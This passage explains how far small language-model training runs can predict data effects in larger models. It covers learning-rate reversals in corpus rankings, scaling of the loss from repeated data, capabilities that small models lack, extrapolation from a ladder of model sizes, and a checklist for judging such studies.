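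Even smaller models can be good enough for some choices. *Olmix* (2026) ranked mixtures of data sources by the average loss on benchmark answers. The ranking from 30-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models, compared with only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter models.

### When the learning rate reverses the result

The DataDecide models of a given size all used the same training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that comparing corpora this way can mislead developers, who will tune the final model's settings to suit whichever corpus they choose. The researchers trained 125-million-parameter models on the web corpus DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus gave better results at one learning rate, and the stricter version gave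 better results at a slightly higher one. Both learning rates were close to the best available, and each comparison used three random seeds.

A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how this can happen:

change in validation loss ≈ −*ηA* + *η*²*B*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *A* measures how well the update suits the validation text, and *B* depends on the curvature of the loss. In an invented example, one corpus has *A* = 2 and *B* = 10, and another has *A* = 1.5 and *B* = 4. The first corpus lowers the loss more at *η* = 0.05 (0.075 compared with 0.065), but the second lowers it more at *η* = 0.1 (0.11 compared with 0.10).

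At very low learning rates the *B* term hardly matters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual learning rate. They tested this on 23 data recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each one. The correlation between the small and large models' rankings of the recipes was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but at low ones it was above 0.92 for all three small architectures.

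The remedy, training the small model at a very low learning rate, is meant for ranking corpora. The evidence for it covers models of up to 1 billion parameters that train on each text once, and the mathematical proof applies only to a much simpler kind of model. Because the small model learns little at such a low rate, the method is unsuitable for finding out how many copies of a text a model must see before memorising it, or whether a backdoor forms.

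The instability is probably worst when two corpora differ throughout. Changing 0.1% of the documents is unlikely to alter the best learning rate much, and keeping all settings the same is the right way to measure a treatment effect for one recipe. But the effect may still depend on the learning rate, as it did for forgetting. Repeating the comparison at two or three learning rates would show whether it does.

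### What stays fixed as the model grows?

"Larger models" can mean larger models trained on the same data or larger models trained on more data, and the answer may differ. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, studied training that passes over the same corpus several times. They compared it with training the same model on an equal number of fresh tokens, and found that the extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, was about

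0.02 × *z*^1.07, where *z* = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

For example, with four passes over 500 million tokens, the formula gives an extra loss of about 0.003 for a model with 30 million parameters and 0.038 for one with 300 million. If the larger model's corpus is also ten times as large, *z* and the extra loss are the same for both models. In the experiments, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion when the corpus stayed fixed, but it barely changed when the unique data grew in proportion to the model.

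A small increase in model size can change which of two repetition counts works better. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss when text derived from Wikipedia was repeated 36 times rather than 24. For an 80-million-parameter model, repeating the text 24 times gave a loss 0.139 nats lower than repeating it 36 times.

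### Behaviours that small models don't have

A change in the data can't show up in the scores if neither of the models being compared can do the task. This happened with the smallest model on the mathematics problems in Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run. König and colleagues point out that researchers can't study a behaviour in models too small to show it.

That size may be smaller than it looks, though. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, a few runs succeeded at sizes where most failed. Training a small model with many random seeds may therefore reveal a skill that a single run would miss. A more sensitive measure can also help, as it did for programming, but it may not measure the same thing, since a model can assign slightly more probability to a correct program and still be unable to write one.

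### Using a ladder of sizes

Researchers can repeat the same comparison in models of several sizes, called a ladder of sizes, to see whether the effect grows, shrinks or reverses. They should decide beforehand how the corpus, the learning rate and the dose will change with size. If possible, they should also use the smaller models to predict the effect in the largest one before training it. Allen-Zhu did something similar for architectures, using large runs to test predictions from synthetic experiments.

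Extrapolating beyond the ladder is much harder. Suppose the effect is 8 points at 100 million parameters, 6 at about 300 million and 4 at 1 billion. With model size on a log scale, a straight line through these results reaches zero at 10 billion. But with three runs per group and a standard deviation of 2 points, each estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% interval for the prediction at 10 billion runs from about −7 to +7, even if the trend is a straight line.

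Developers have had more success predicting overall loss. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers accurately predicted from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the difference between two corpora may be smaller than the error in such a prediction. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none chose corpora more accurately for the same compute than ranking them at one small size. Ranking at one size can't show whether one corpus will overtake another as models grow. The trends in Magnusson and colleagues' data often crossed, though noise made real crossings hard to identify.

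### Checks for a reader

- How many models did the researchers train for each condition? Do the error bars include variation between those models, or only between questions and prompts?
- Do they show the result of every run, so that outliers and separate clusters are visible?
- If they found no effect, could the experiment have detected one large enough to matter?
- Did they make the change and measure the outcome that the conclusion is about, or use cheaper substitutes?
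- Could the control model do the task better than chance?
- Does the result survive a different learning rate?
- If they compared several sizes, did the amount of data stay fixed or grow with the model?
- How far is the largest model they tested from the models in the conclusion?
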